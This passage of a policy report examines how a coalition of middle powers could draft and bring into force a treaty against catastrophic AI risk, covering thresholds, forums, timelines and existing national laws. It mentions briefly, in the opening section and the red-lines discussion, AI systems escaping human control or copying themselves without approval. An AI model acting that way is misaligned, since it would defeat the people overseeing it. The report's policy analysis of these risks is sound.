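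Costs also differ between members. A shutdown in Johor would cost Malaysia investment but cost Togo almost nothing. Payments from members that risk little to members that risk a lot could make the bargain fairer, and Barrett notes that side payments can help bring poorer countries into a treaty.

A larger problem is that one developer can cause a catastrophe alone. If nine of ten countries with equal carbon emissions cut theirs, the last can do only about a tenth of the original damage. An engineered disease or an AI system that escapes human control could do all of its damage from one laboratory. Covering only some developers still reduces the risk. Suppose two developers each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 9.75 percent. A rule that made one of them perfectly safe would cut that to 5 percent. But adding fifty countries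 to the coalition would not reduce the risk further if none of them influenced the second developer.

Penalties may also fail against the countries that matter most. A government might believe that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) will gain a permanent advantage over all others. It would then estimate the cost of stopping to be so high that no realistic tariff could exceed *c* − *b*.

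In Barrett's model, outsiders get the full benefit of what members do. That holds for preventing a pandemic, but a coalition could also produce benefits that it reserves for members, such as test results, incident warnings and shared computing power. These would give a small country a reason to join even if nobody were in a position to punish it for staying out.

### The 20 percent threshold

Even with penalties, the countries that commit first can lose if too few others join. In the worked example, if three countries bound themselves to act and no fourth joined, each would lose 1. A participation threshold protects them because no country has to act until enough others have ratified.

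Under a recent proposal, a treaty among middle powers to prevent superintelligence would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The threshold is meant to be high enough to put meaningful pressure on the United States and China, but low enough for a coalition to reach without either of them. Before then, governments could show that they were willing to join without provoking a frontier power while they were still weak. The proposal's trade restrictions and rising penalties would begin only after the treaty took effect.

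Setting the threshold by combined weight avoids a mistake in the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. That treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and it still isn't in force because several of them, including the United States, China and India, haven't ratified it. A weighted threshold doesn't require any particular country to ratify, although a very large one may still have a veto in practice.

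Barrett's four members stay because the other three would stop cooperating if one left. A threshold for starting the treaty doesn't create that incentive by itself. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership later falls below the number needed to start it, unless the text says otherwise. To give large members the same reason to stay, drafters would have to add a clause suspending the main duties if the coalition fell below 20 percent. That clause would discourage members from leaving, but it would also let one large member suspend those duties for everyone by leaving.

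The drafters would also need to specify how GDP is measured. India has 3.2 percent of the world total at market exchange rates, but 8.6 percent at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The shares below use the IMF's GDP forecasts for 2026 and the UN's population projections for 2025.

| Group | GDP, market rates | GDP, purchasing-power parity | Population | Reaches 20% on GDP and population? |
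|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS without China | 10.2% | 19.8% | 30.7% | No |
| African Union | 2.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | No |
| ASEAN | 3.5% | 6.4% | 8.5% | No |
| EU, Japan and Brazil | 23.3% | 19.4% | 9.5% | No |
| EU and African Union | 20.7% | 19.5% | 24.3% | At market rates only |
| EU and India | 21.0% | 22.3% | 23.2% | Yes |

The BRICS row covers Brazil, Russia, India, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. It leaves out Saudi Arabia, whose status has been unclear since the group invited it in 2023. Adding Saudi Arabia would raise the group's share at purchasing-power parity to 21.0 percent, enough to pass. At market exchange rates, the group's share would be 11.3 percent, barely more than half of what it needs.

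Market rates are the better measure for this purpose because a developer in California pays for its chips and engineers in dollars, so it needs to know how many dollars its Indian customers can spend. At market rates, a coalition of middle-income countries needs China or rich members to reach the threshold for its treaty to take effect. The middle-income countries other than China have more than half of the world's people but produce only about 18 percent of world GDP. At purchasing-power parity they produce nearly a third, which would be enough to reach the threshold.

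GDP is a rough guide to leverage over AI companies. Russia and Iran count towards the BRICS total, but OpenAI doesn't offer its services in either country, so neither can threaten to take away its customers. Without them, the group's share of world GDP at market exchange rates falls from 10.2 to 7.7 percent. Malaysia has only 0.4 percent of world GDP, but its data centres give it far more leverage than that figure suggests. Even a coalition that reached 20 percent would face two frontier powers with a combined 42 percent. The threshold helps reassure the first countries that ratify, but reaching it wouldn't show that the coalition is strong enough to change what those powers do.

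### A regional bloc or an issue coalition

A regional bloc already has a staff, regular meetings and a way of adopting rules, though some blocs let a single member stop a decision. Its members also expect to deal with each other for decades on trade, borders and much else, so they have more to lose by walking out. But nobody chose them for their influence over AI. The African Union and ASEAN both fall far short of 20 percent of world GDP, however GDP is measured, though the African Union will probably pass 20 percent of world population around 2030.

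A coalition formed around a single issue can choose members for what they contribute. India could bring users, Malaysia data centres, and Brazil a large market and a court that has already blocked a major platform. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has argued for this kind of cooperation among middle powers. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) calls the approach he prefers "variable geometry", in which different groups of like-minded countries take on different problems instead of relying on one institution. But a single-issue coalition would have to create its own procedures, and a member that left would lose only the benefits of that one agreement.

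Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai also think that coordination on particular issues is more likely than a united Global South. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) sort countries into four types by what they can do and what they want from AI governance. They assess ability in five areas, including infrastructure, skills and regulatory capacity, and use strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of cooperation to infer what countries want.

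| Type | Main examples | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Using AI for development |
| Rule-balancing | ASEAN | Adapting outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the UAE, Saudi Arabia | Technological and regulatory independence |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean island states | Working through regional and global bodies |

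The types are broad enough that the ASEAN type includes both Singapore, which has an AI safety institute, and Laos, whose GDP per person is less than one-fortieth of Singapore's. Still, the types help a negotiator guess what each government will want. An African ministry may want cheap computing power in return for signing, and India may refuse any inspection that looks like foreign control.

Cai and Guan expect countries to coordinate on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. They don't list catastrophic risk, and work on it could conflict with the interest in open models, since a country that depends on these models has a reason to oppose limits on releasing them. A coalition on catastrophic risk would probably also have to offer members some of what is on the list. Shared computing power is the most natural choice, because members could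 use the same machines for local projects and for testing models.

### With or without China

Adding China would make the coalition large enough. BRICS, including China, has 27.1 percent of world GDP at market rates and 47.9 percent of world population. China's membership would also bring Chinese developers under the rule, which African and Latin American countries cannot do by restraining their own.

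*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of training and prohibit dangerous research, with extensive verification because the two countries don't trust each other. This design fits the risk much better than a treaty among countries that train no frontier models. But the institute concedes that the political will for it doesn't yet exist, and middle-income countries can't create that will in the United States and China just by preferring this design.

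If China joined at the start without the United States, it would help write the rules for its own companies and could weaken those rules. Washington could also easily present the coalition as a Chinese project and press its partners to stay away. It seems better to draft the text without either country and then let both join on identical terms. The drawback is that the coalition would get no Chinese commitments at first, and a finished text may annoy a government that had no part in writing it.

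### With or without high-income states

High-income members would bring money, wealthy customers and, in several cases, institutes that can already test frontier models. They also share some of middle-income countries' vulnerability, because they can lose access to American models through decisions they have no say in. Brookings reports that in June 2026 an American directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

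Shared vulnerability doesn't mean that these states want joint regulation. ECFR's *Capability club*, written before India hosted an AI summit in February 2026, proposes an EU-led group that could include Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The members would pool research and computing power to reduce their dependence on the United States and China. The paper leaves regulation for later because most middle powers, such as Japan and India, are uninterested in it and put innovation first. That is a serious obstacle, since India is the member that a coalition most needs. A club founded to catch up with frontier developers could also end up with frontier developers of its own to protect.

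Rich members might also write duties that suit their own ministries. A two-tier agreement could help. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) models a climate club in which second-tier countries must set a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. In the model, emission cuts are four and a half times as large as without coordination. In an AI coalition, the EU and India might test AI models while Kenya and Togo collected incident reports and recognised the test results. However, Iverson's stable first tier consists of the United States and the EU, and a first tier without the United States could impose only much smaller penalties.

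The double threshold also gives poorer members some protection. In a coalition of the EU and India, the EU would have 85 percent of the combined GDP, but India would have 77 percent of the population. Neither could bring the treaty into force alone, so each would have a reason to accept some of the other's terms.

### Democracies only, or all comers

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that democracies coordinate their AI regulation, share advanced chips with trusted partners and restrict their adversaries' access. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026), Jordan Ryan welcomes Amodei's support for binding rules but objects to the closed membership. He argues that a disease designed with an AI model's help would also harm non-members, and that countries are more likely to obey rules they helped write. Developing countries appear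 in Amodei's essay only once, as recipients of benefits the coalition might share, though weak health systems and poor cyber defences leave many of them badly exposed.

Ryan also argues that verification requires access to the places where the risks are, including places the coalition distrusts. He points to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. This argument is less convincing than his argument about legitimacy, because broad membership doesn't by itself produce inspections. Nearly every country belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, but it still has no verification system because talks on one collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Ryan discusses that failure and concludes that governments should start designing verification early.

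For a coalition of middle-income countries, a more immediate problem with a test of democracy is that somebody has to decide who passes. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute whose ratings political scientists use widely, has classed India as an "electoral autocracy" since 2021. If the coalition adopted V-Dem's ratings, it would exclude India, the one country that makes its population threshold easy to reach. It would also exclude Viet Nam, one of the largest sources of ChatGPT's traffic among middle-income countries.

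If the coalition admitted any state that signed, a government could collect the benefits and never enforce the rule. Judging applicants by their conduct would be more useful than judging them by their political system. The coalition could admit any state that had passed the required law, named an agency to enforce it and agreed to let other members check its compliance. Some democracies would fail that test, at least at first. Some authoritarian states might meet the formal requirements without enforcing the law, so the checks would have to continue after admission.

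### A possible starting group

These considerations favour a small drafting group whose members are chosen for their leverage, with a larger partner joining later. Suppose India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kenya wrote the treaty. They have 25.0 percent of the world's people but only 6.9 percent of its GDP at market exchange rates, so the treaty would not yet bind them. If the EU then ratified it, the coalition would have 30.4 percent of the world's people and 24.8 percent of its GDP, and the treaty would take effect.

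This group would depend heavily on the EU and India. Without the EU it would have only 6.9 percent of world GDP, and without India only 12.6 percent of world population. Either could demand concessions in return for ratifying. The other members could reduce India's bargaining power by bringing in the rest of the African Union, which would keep the population share above 20 percent even if India refused. Replacing the EU would be harder. Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have only 12.1 percent of world GDP, so the coalition would fall just short even if all five joined.

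## Choosing a forum and the order of steps

India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kenya, the drafting countries in that example, all belong to the United Nations. Three are in BRICS, and four seem to have joined a new AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2026. But a forum that suits discussion of a rule may be unsuitable for adopting it, especially if the United States or China can block the decision. The founders also have to decide whether to begin with voluntary measures, wait for a crisis to make governments more willing to act, or go straight to a treaty.

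### The forums compared

| Forum | Members | Subject | How it decides | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Civilian AI | Discussion only; two co-chairs write a summary | Summary of the July 2026 meeting |
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts | Evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Experts write reports that don't prescribe policy | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
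| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Whatever the host chooses | Voluntary declarations | New Delhi declaration, February 2026 |
| BRICS | 10 or 11 countries, including China | Politics, security and economics | Consensus | New Delhi Declaration, September 2026 |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Mainly economics | Consensus | Johannesburg declaration, November 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | AI, human rights and democracy | Binds its parties once in force | Treaty text, 2024 |
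| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding countries, including China | AI development and governance | Unclear | Founding agreement, July 2026 |

The UN has the widest membership but the weakest procedure. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), limits the Dialogue to non-military AI and to two days a year. The Dialogue produces a summary by its co-chairs rather than a text that governments could adopt.

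The resolution also requires the 2027 co-chairs to consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. A coalition could use the consultations to get incident reporting or catastrophic risk into a UN text. It shouldn't rely on the Dialogue much beyond the consultations, because the General Assembly may decide at the same review whether the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel continue.

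Most governments came to Geneva with priorities other than catastrophic risk. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, and IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging. These were AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation, but not catastrophic risk. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, adds that the national statements offered very little on which forum should keep AI from threatening peace or security.

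Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a UN summit that week that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She also argued that groups of countries could act before a global framework existed (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). She was talking mainly about protecting children, but her reasoning applies at least as well to a rule on frontier models, where agreement is harder.

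The Scientific Panel may be more useful to a coalition than the Dialogue. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality, so a minister in Nairobi can cite its findings without appearing to side with Washington or Beijing. The panel's preliminary report warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, added that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm (UN News, 2026). The panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, but it can't recommend a rule because the resolution requires its reports to be "non-prescriptive".

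The AI summits have no charter or fixed membership, which gives each host unusual influence. Britain used the first one, in 2023, to get 28 countries and the EU to acknowledge that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya were among them. Later hosts widened the agenda, and India's summit in February 2026 concentrated on development and access. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, but the commitments were voluntary. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. A coalition could show a draft treaty there to dozens of governments and most of the leading developers, but the summit has no procedure for adopting one.

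BRICS and the G20 can produce agreed texts, but both work by consensus. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) reports that the BRICS leaders, meeting in New Delhi on 12 September, called for wider access to AI and for safeguards, and promised to implement an earlier statement on AI governance. The declaration, which the news site Ummid published as *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), lists consensus as one of the group's basic principles. India could use its year as chair to raise a subject, but it couldn't outvote China, and its term ends this month.

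The United States has the same blocking power in the G20. It boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, then took over the presidency for 2026 and excluded South Africa. Britain takes over in 2027, which should make the forum easier to use, but any G20 text on frontier models would still need American and Chinese consent.

Of these forums, only the Council of Europe's convention on AI is built around binding duties for states. It had 44 signatory states in December 2025, according to Ebner, Jamal and colleagues in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it largely exempts national security and research on systems not yet available for use. The research exemption excludes tests that could interfere with human rights. That might include a test like OpenAI's in July 2026, but a lawyer would have to make the case.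 None of the five drafting countries helped negotiate the convention, so each could join only if invited with the consent of every existing party.

The convention's language may also be a problem. EJIL: Talk! found that the Group of 77's joint statement with China in Geneva didn't mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay made them central. A coalition that needs both the EU and much of the Group of 77 would probably find it easier to agree on preventing mass casualties than on a complete theory of rights.

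The newest forum is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China first proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement commits WAICO to making AI safe, fair and beneficial (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system, although the UN Secretary-General attended the signing. China also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, which responds to governments' demand in Geneva for capacity-building.

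WAICO's membership overlaps heavily with the proposed drafting group. China Economic Review lists Brazil and Indonesia as founding members. A full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* adds Malaysia and Kenya but not India, though a car and technology website is a weak source for treaty membership. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) gives the organisation's aims but doesn't explain how members vote, which a government should learn before taking a draft there. Even with a fair voting rule, WAICO would be an awkward place to write duties for Chinese developers, because China proposed it, hosts it and pays for some of what the other members want from it.

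The coalition would therefore do better to adopt its treaty at its own conference, open to any state that accepts the terms. It could still use the UN for evidence and wording, and the Geneva summit for publicity.

### Voluntary measures first

Ebner and colleagues recommend starting with soft law. In a 2025–26 applied research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, they asked which kinds of cooperation could reduce catastrophic AI risk while formal diplomacy is slow. They reviewed the literature, surveyed experts and conducted semi-structured interviews, with Latin America as the main case and the African Union as a comparison.

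The general survey had 17 respondents, including diplomats, policymakers, technical experts, academics and people from companies and civil society. Twelve described their role as advisory. On average, respondents rated their region's ability to anticipate and manage AI risks at 5.41 out of 10. On a similar scale for worry about catastrophic risk, 14 of the 17 (82 percent) chose six or higher.

The respondents thought the most feasible areas for cooperation were capacity-building, incident reporting and shared risk taxonomies (agreed lists of the kinds of harm to watch for). They thought the least feasible were sharing details of advanced models and access to computing power. Their leading answer to what such cooperation needs most was political buy-in, followed by legitimacy and inclusivity, and then legal authority.

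These answers fit what governments said in Geneva about capacity-building. Incident reporting is also practical, because five countries can agree on a form and start exchanging reports within a few months without permission from a parliament or a developer. The result on computing power is less welcome, since shared machines are one of the main benefits a coalition might offer its members. EJIL: Talk! identified access to AI technology as the theme most likely to produce commitments at the UN. The two findings are compatible, because many countries want access but few have computing power to spare.

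But the survey is weak evidence for a strategy. The sample is so small that each respondent accounts for about six percentage points, and the researchers had trouble recruiting African experts, some of whom cancelled interviews. The respondents were also less worried about some of the dangers that a rule on frontier models would target. When they combined severity with probability, they ranked military use first, loss of control second to last, and help with biological weapons last. Still, 59 percent rated the impact of losing control as high or very high.

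Some of the Latin American respondents doubted informal diplomacy itself, with four in nine rating its effectiveness at 1 or 2 out of 5. This probably means four people, since the regional percentages all fit a group of nine. Ebner and colleagues treat voluntary cooperation as a bridge to binding rules, not a replacement for them.

Interim voluntary measures can easily become permanent. A government that has endorsed a declaration can tell voters it has acted, and it loses nothing by delaying the next stage. In September, the BRICS leaders' main promise on AI governance was to implement an existing statement. Voluntary measures are more likely to lead to the next stage if they have a deadline and produce something officials use every week, such as a working incident register.

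Costa Rica has proposed minimum interoperability by 2027. Interoperable rules can work together without being identical. For example, Brazil's regulator could read and act on an incident report filed in Malaysia if both countries used the same categories. That is a realistic aim for one year. But weak rules can also be interoperable, so the target would need to include a minimum level of safety.

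### Waiting for a crisis

The case for waiting begins with the claim that governments can't agree on binding rules for now. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that better summits can't change this because the main governments' interests conflict. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from accepting a treaty's limits. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Middle powers have become less willing to regulate frontier technology strictly because they fear losing access to it. International institutions can't force any of these governments to act.

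A crisis might make inaction worse for countries than coordinating. The paper's examples of possible crises include a failure of the financial system, misuse of autonomous weapons and loss of control over an AI system. Its historical cases include the Chernobyl nuclear accident, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, after which governments adopted or strengthened rules that experts had long wanted.

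Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to write "off-the-shelf" treaty texts now, with agreed red lines, so that negotiators can use them as soon as a crisis occurs. A red line is a capability or use of AI that a rule forbids outright. They also want AI safety institutes to have formal powers in an emergency, and governments to decide in advance what would trigger their own emergency powers. They warn that countries that have prepared will impose policy on those that haven't.

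Chernobyl supports this advice. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and exactly five months later states adopted two conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. They could move so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The guidelines had achieved little before the accident, but they gave negotiators a basis for the conventions. States did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994.

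The COVID-19 pandemic is a warning against assuming that a large enough disaster will make states agree on rules. States adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the first outbreak, and the United States had withdrawn from the talks. Wilkinson and colleagues also treat the pandemic as a cautionary case.

Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, and when the BRICS leaders met two months later, they still adopted general language on AI safety and access. The breach caused no deaths and little visible damage, and it evidently wasn't enough to produce a binding rule in that forum. Nobody knows how much worse an incident would have to be, and some that would certainly be bad enough, such as an engineered pandemic, could kill millions of people before negotiators met.

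The argument also has a gap when applied to coalitions. Conflict between the United States and China can block a treaty that needs their consent, but it can't stop India, Brazil and the EU from ratifying one among themselves. The more serious obstacle for a coalition is its own members' reluctance. India's preference for innovation over regulation would be a problem even if the United States and China had no objection.

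### A treaty first

The Global Call for AI Red Lines set the most ambitious timetable, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement mechanisms, by the end of 2026. Its supporters launched it in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, and more than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. Its examples of possible red lines included AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval.

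With less than four weeks of 2026 left, none of the forums described above has produced such an agreement. The Global Dialogue could not have, because its mandate ends with a summary. Experts are still discussing the idea. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global dialogue on AI governance* describes an event in Geneva on a possible Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, where researchers launched a comparison of eight jurisdictions, including India, Brazil and South Africa as well as the United States and China. They found some common ground, for example on measuring frontier models and evaluating them before release. That common ground would help a drafter, but it is far from a treaty with enforcement.

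Fifteen months can be long enough to agree on a treaty, even though the red lines campaign missed its deadline. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister invited other governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines by the end of the following year. Negotiators worked outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member could block a decision, and 122 states signed in December 1997, 14 months after the invitation. The treaty entered into force in March 1999. Canada had the power to convene a treaty conference, which the red lines campaign's eminent signatories lacked.

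The landmine treaty also shows the limits of moving without the strongest states. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The ban still achieved a lot because its members destroyed their own mines, but most middle-income countries have no frontier models to give up. If they signed a treaty that only condemned dangerous training in the United States or China, they could finish it quickly, but it would change very little. A coalition that copied the landmine treaty's procedure would need duties its members could carry out themselves, such as refusing to let untested models into their markets.

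Unlike the other two orders, starting with the treaty requires governments to say early what they would accept as law, so the founders learn within months whether India or the EU is serious. The main risk is a bad rule that is hard to change. Officials who have never handled an AI incident may write a reporting duty that no company can follow, and amending a treaty usually takes another round of ratifications.

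In October 2026 LaForge and Orr argued for a shared safety agenda and an international agency. Somebody does need to receive incident reports and keep them comparable. But a permanent agency needs a founding agreement, staff and a budget, so it would probably take at least as long to establish as a treaty. The coalition could begin with a small office of officials on loan to one member's ministry and turn it into an agency if the treaty enters into force.

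### A sample plan

The three orders of work can run at the same time. The drafting countries can exchange incident reports while their lawyers write the treaty, and they can prepare an emergency version in case a crisis comes first. For the UN process, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) similarly suggested using the months before the second Dialogue to consolidate areas of agreement and prepare more structured proposals.

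The plan below starts in January 2027 with the same five countries. It assumes the same pace as the landmine treaty, which took 14 months to reach signature and another 15 to enter into force. That is optimistic, because the landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications from any states, while this one needs members with 20 percent of world GDP and population.

| By | What must exist | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
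| 31 January 2027 | A written mandate from at least four of the five governments, each naming a lead official and a budget | Those that are ready start with incident reporting only |
| 2 May 2027 | A shared incident form and list of risks, and a contact point in each country that has handled a practice report | Fix the form before inviting more countries |
| 1 June 2027 | A complete draft treaty and a two-page emergency version | Take only the incident form to the Geneva summit |
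| 30 September 2027 | Written comments from the EU, a host for the treaty conference and a rule allowing adoption by a two-thirds vote | Find other rich partners or lower the GDP threshold |
| 31 March 2028 | An adopted text, open for signature, and a bill ready for each founding country's parliament | Publish the draft as a model law |
| 31 December 2028 | Laws in force in at least three founding countries, with a named agency in each | Delay admitting new members |
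| 30 June 2029 | Ratifications from states with 20 percent of world GDP and population | Keep the national laws and recognise each other's reports |

The first two deadlines fall before the Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, whom the General Assembly's president appointed in October 2026, will need material for their consultations on common understandings. A form that five countries already use would be a stronger submission than another statement of principles. The draft treaty has to be ready by June because the Geneva summit is the best chance that year to present it to the EU and the developers together.

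The two-thirds rule at the September conference is important because it lets the other participants outvote a reluctant one. Under consensus, that participant could weaken the text and then decline to ratify it. But the founders would be foolish to outvote India or the EU on a central duty, since the treaty probably can't take effect without both.

The emergency version would contain only a duty to report serious incidents, a duty to preserve evidence and a promise to meet within 72 hours. The founders should agree in advance on what activates it, for example an AI system that disrupts hospitals or payments in two member countries, and let any three of the five governments decide whether that has happened. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force if they agree. Some constitutions restrict this, so each government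 would need its lawyers to check by June 2027 which duties it could accept without a vote in parliament.

National laws come six months before the final deadline because the treaty might never get enough ratifications to take effect. If the EU declined to ratify in 2029, Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia could still require reports from developers under their own statutes and share those reports with each other. They would have less power over a company than the full coalition would, but their 30 months of work would still have produced binding rules.

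## Drafting a common rule from the laws members already have

The sample plan gives the drafting countries until June 2027 to write a treaty and until the end of 2028 to put it into national law. They would save time by borrowing wording that regulators and companies already use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a survey by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), is the best guide to what they could borrow.

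### What twenty jurisdictions have written

The researchers studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibitions (including how breaches would be detected), and reporting serious incidents. They used AI models to help find and translate passages, and a researcher checked every record against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers recorded a provision as absent only after a completed search had found nothing.

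The paper identifies 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of these, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU (26) and Brazil (18) account for more than half of them. The paper counts ten jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own but names only nine: France, Germany, Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The tenth is probably the United Arab Emirates, whose only binding provisions apply in a financial free zone in Dubai. Although France and Germany are on the list, EU law applies there directly.

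The paper is inconsistent about whether any developer outside the EU has a binding duty to test its models. According to the abstract, none does, but the detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act on AI as such a duty, alongside Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The wording of Article 30 probably explains the difference. Companies must try to get "high-impact" AI verified or certified in advance, and the act defines high-impact AI by its use, in fields such as healthcare and energy. The statute is binding, but a regulator would struggle to punish a company that had tried and failed. Article 55 is the better model for a treaty because it requires developers of the most capable models to test them, including by simulating attacks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't.

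The counts are a rough guide to how much law exists. The survey counted each section of a document separately, so a long guideline can have a higher count than a short statute. It also left out defence, as well as AI laws that don't address general-purpose models, so a country with no provisions in the survey may still have an AI law.

### The bills and laws of middle-income countries

Six of the twenty jurisdictions surveyed are middle-income countries: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Three of them are in the sample drafting group, but the group's other two members, Indonesia and Malaysia, are not in the survey. The survey also omits Viet Nam and Kazakhstan, two upper-middle-income countries that have recently passed AI laws.

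| Country | Main text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | AI framework bill | Passed the Senate in 2024, waiting in the Chamber of Deputies |
| India | Rules for online platforms; national AI guidelines | Rules in force; guidelines voluntary |
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill | Senate committee has advised against it |
| Nigeria | Digital economy and e-governance bill | Apparently not yet passed |
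| Peru | Criminal statute | In force, but contains only prohibitions |
| South Africa | Draft national AI policy | Withdrawn in April |
| Viet Nam | AI law | In force since March |
| Kazakhstan | AI law | In force since January |

Brazil has 18 binding provisions, but they cover election material, crimes and the courts' own use of AI. The bill that would apply to developers has stalled. The president of the Chamber of Deputies promised a vote in June 2026, according to Correio Braziliense's *Câmara vai votar projeto que restringe poder das big techs* (2026). On 9 June he postponed it until the Chamber and the Senate could agree, as Lins reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). By 5 November the deputy in charge had not filed an opinion, and any change the Chamber makes will send the bill back to the Senate, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's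 AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

Most of the Brazilian bill would take effect 730 days after publication as law. To meet the sample plan's deadline of 31 December 2028, Brazil would have to publish it by 1 January 2027, which is almost impossible because the bill has no committee opinion. A short separate bill on frontier models, with an earlier starting date, would have a better chance of meeting the deadline.

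Kenya's bill has met more direct opposition. On 7 October, a Senate committee recommended that the Senate drop it and wait for a national AI policy (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026). The bill was due for a second reading on 26 November, but the Senate had published no result by 1 December. The committee thought heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of the market. Ngugi writes in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026) that this worry has some basis, because Kenya's AI sector consists largely of start-ups that adapt open-source tools on thin margins. A rule that applied only to frontier developers would avoid most of this objection.

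The bill's origins also hurt it. A nominated senator sponsored it while the ICT ministry was consulting on a separate policy (Orembo 2026, *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*). A coalition's bill would probably do better if the ministry that negotiated the treaty introduced it.

Nigeria's bill has been expected to pass for most of the year. It entered the Senate in July 2024 but had received only a first reading in the House of Representatives by the spring of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Nigerian Deputy Speaker touts DPI bill as ‘historic opportunity’* (2026). In July 2026, a Senate committee chair expected it to become law within weeks, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). *Nigeria Moves to Approve Landmark Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reports that the bill would let the regulator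 block AI systems it considers unsafe, a power that a coalition would want.

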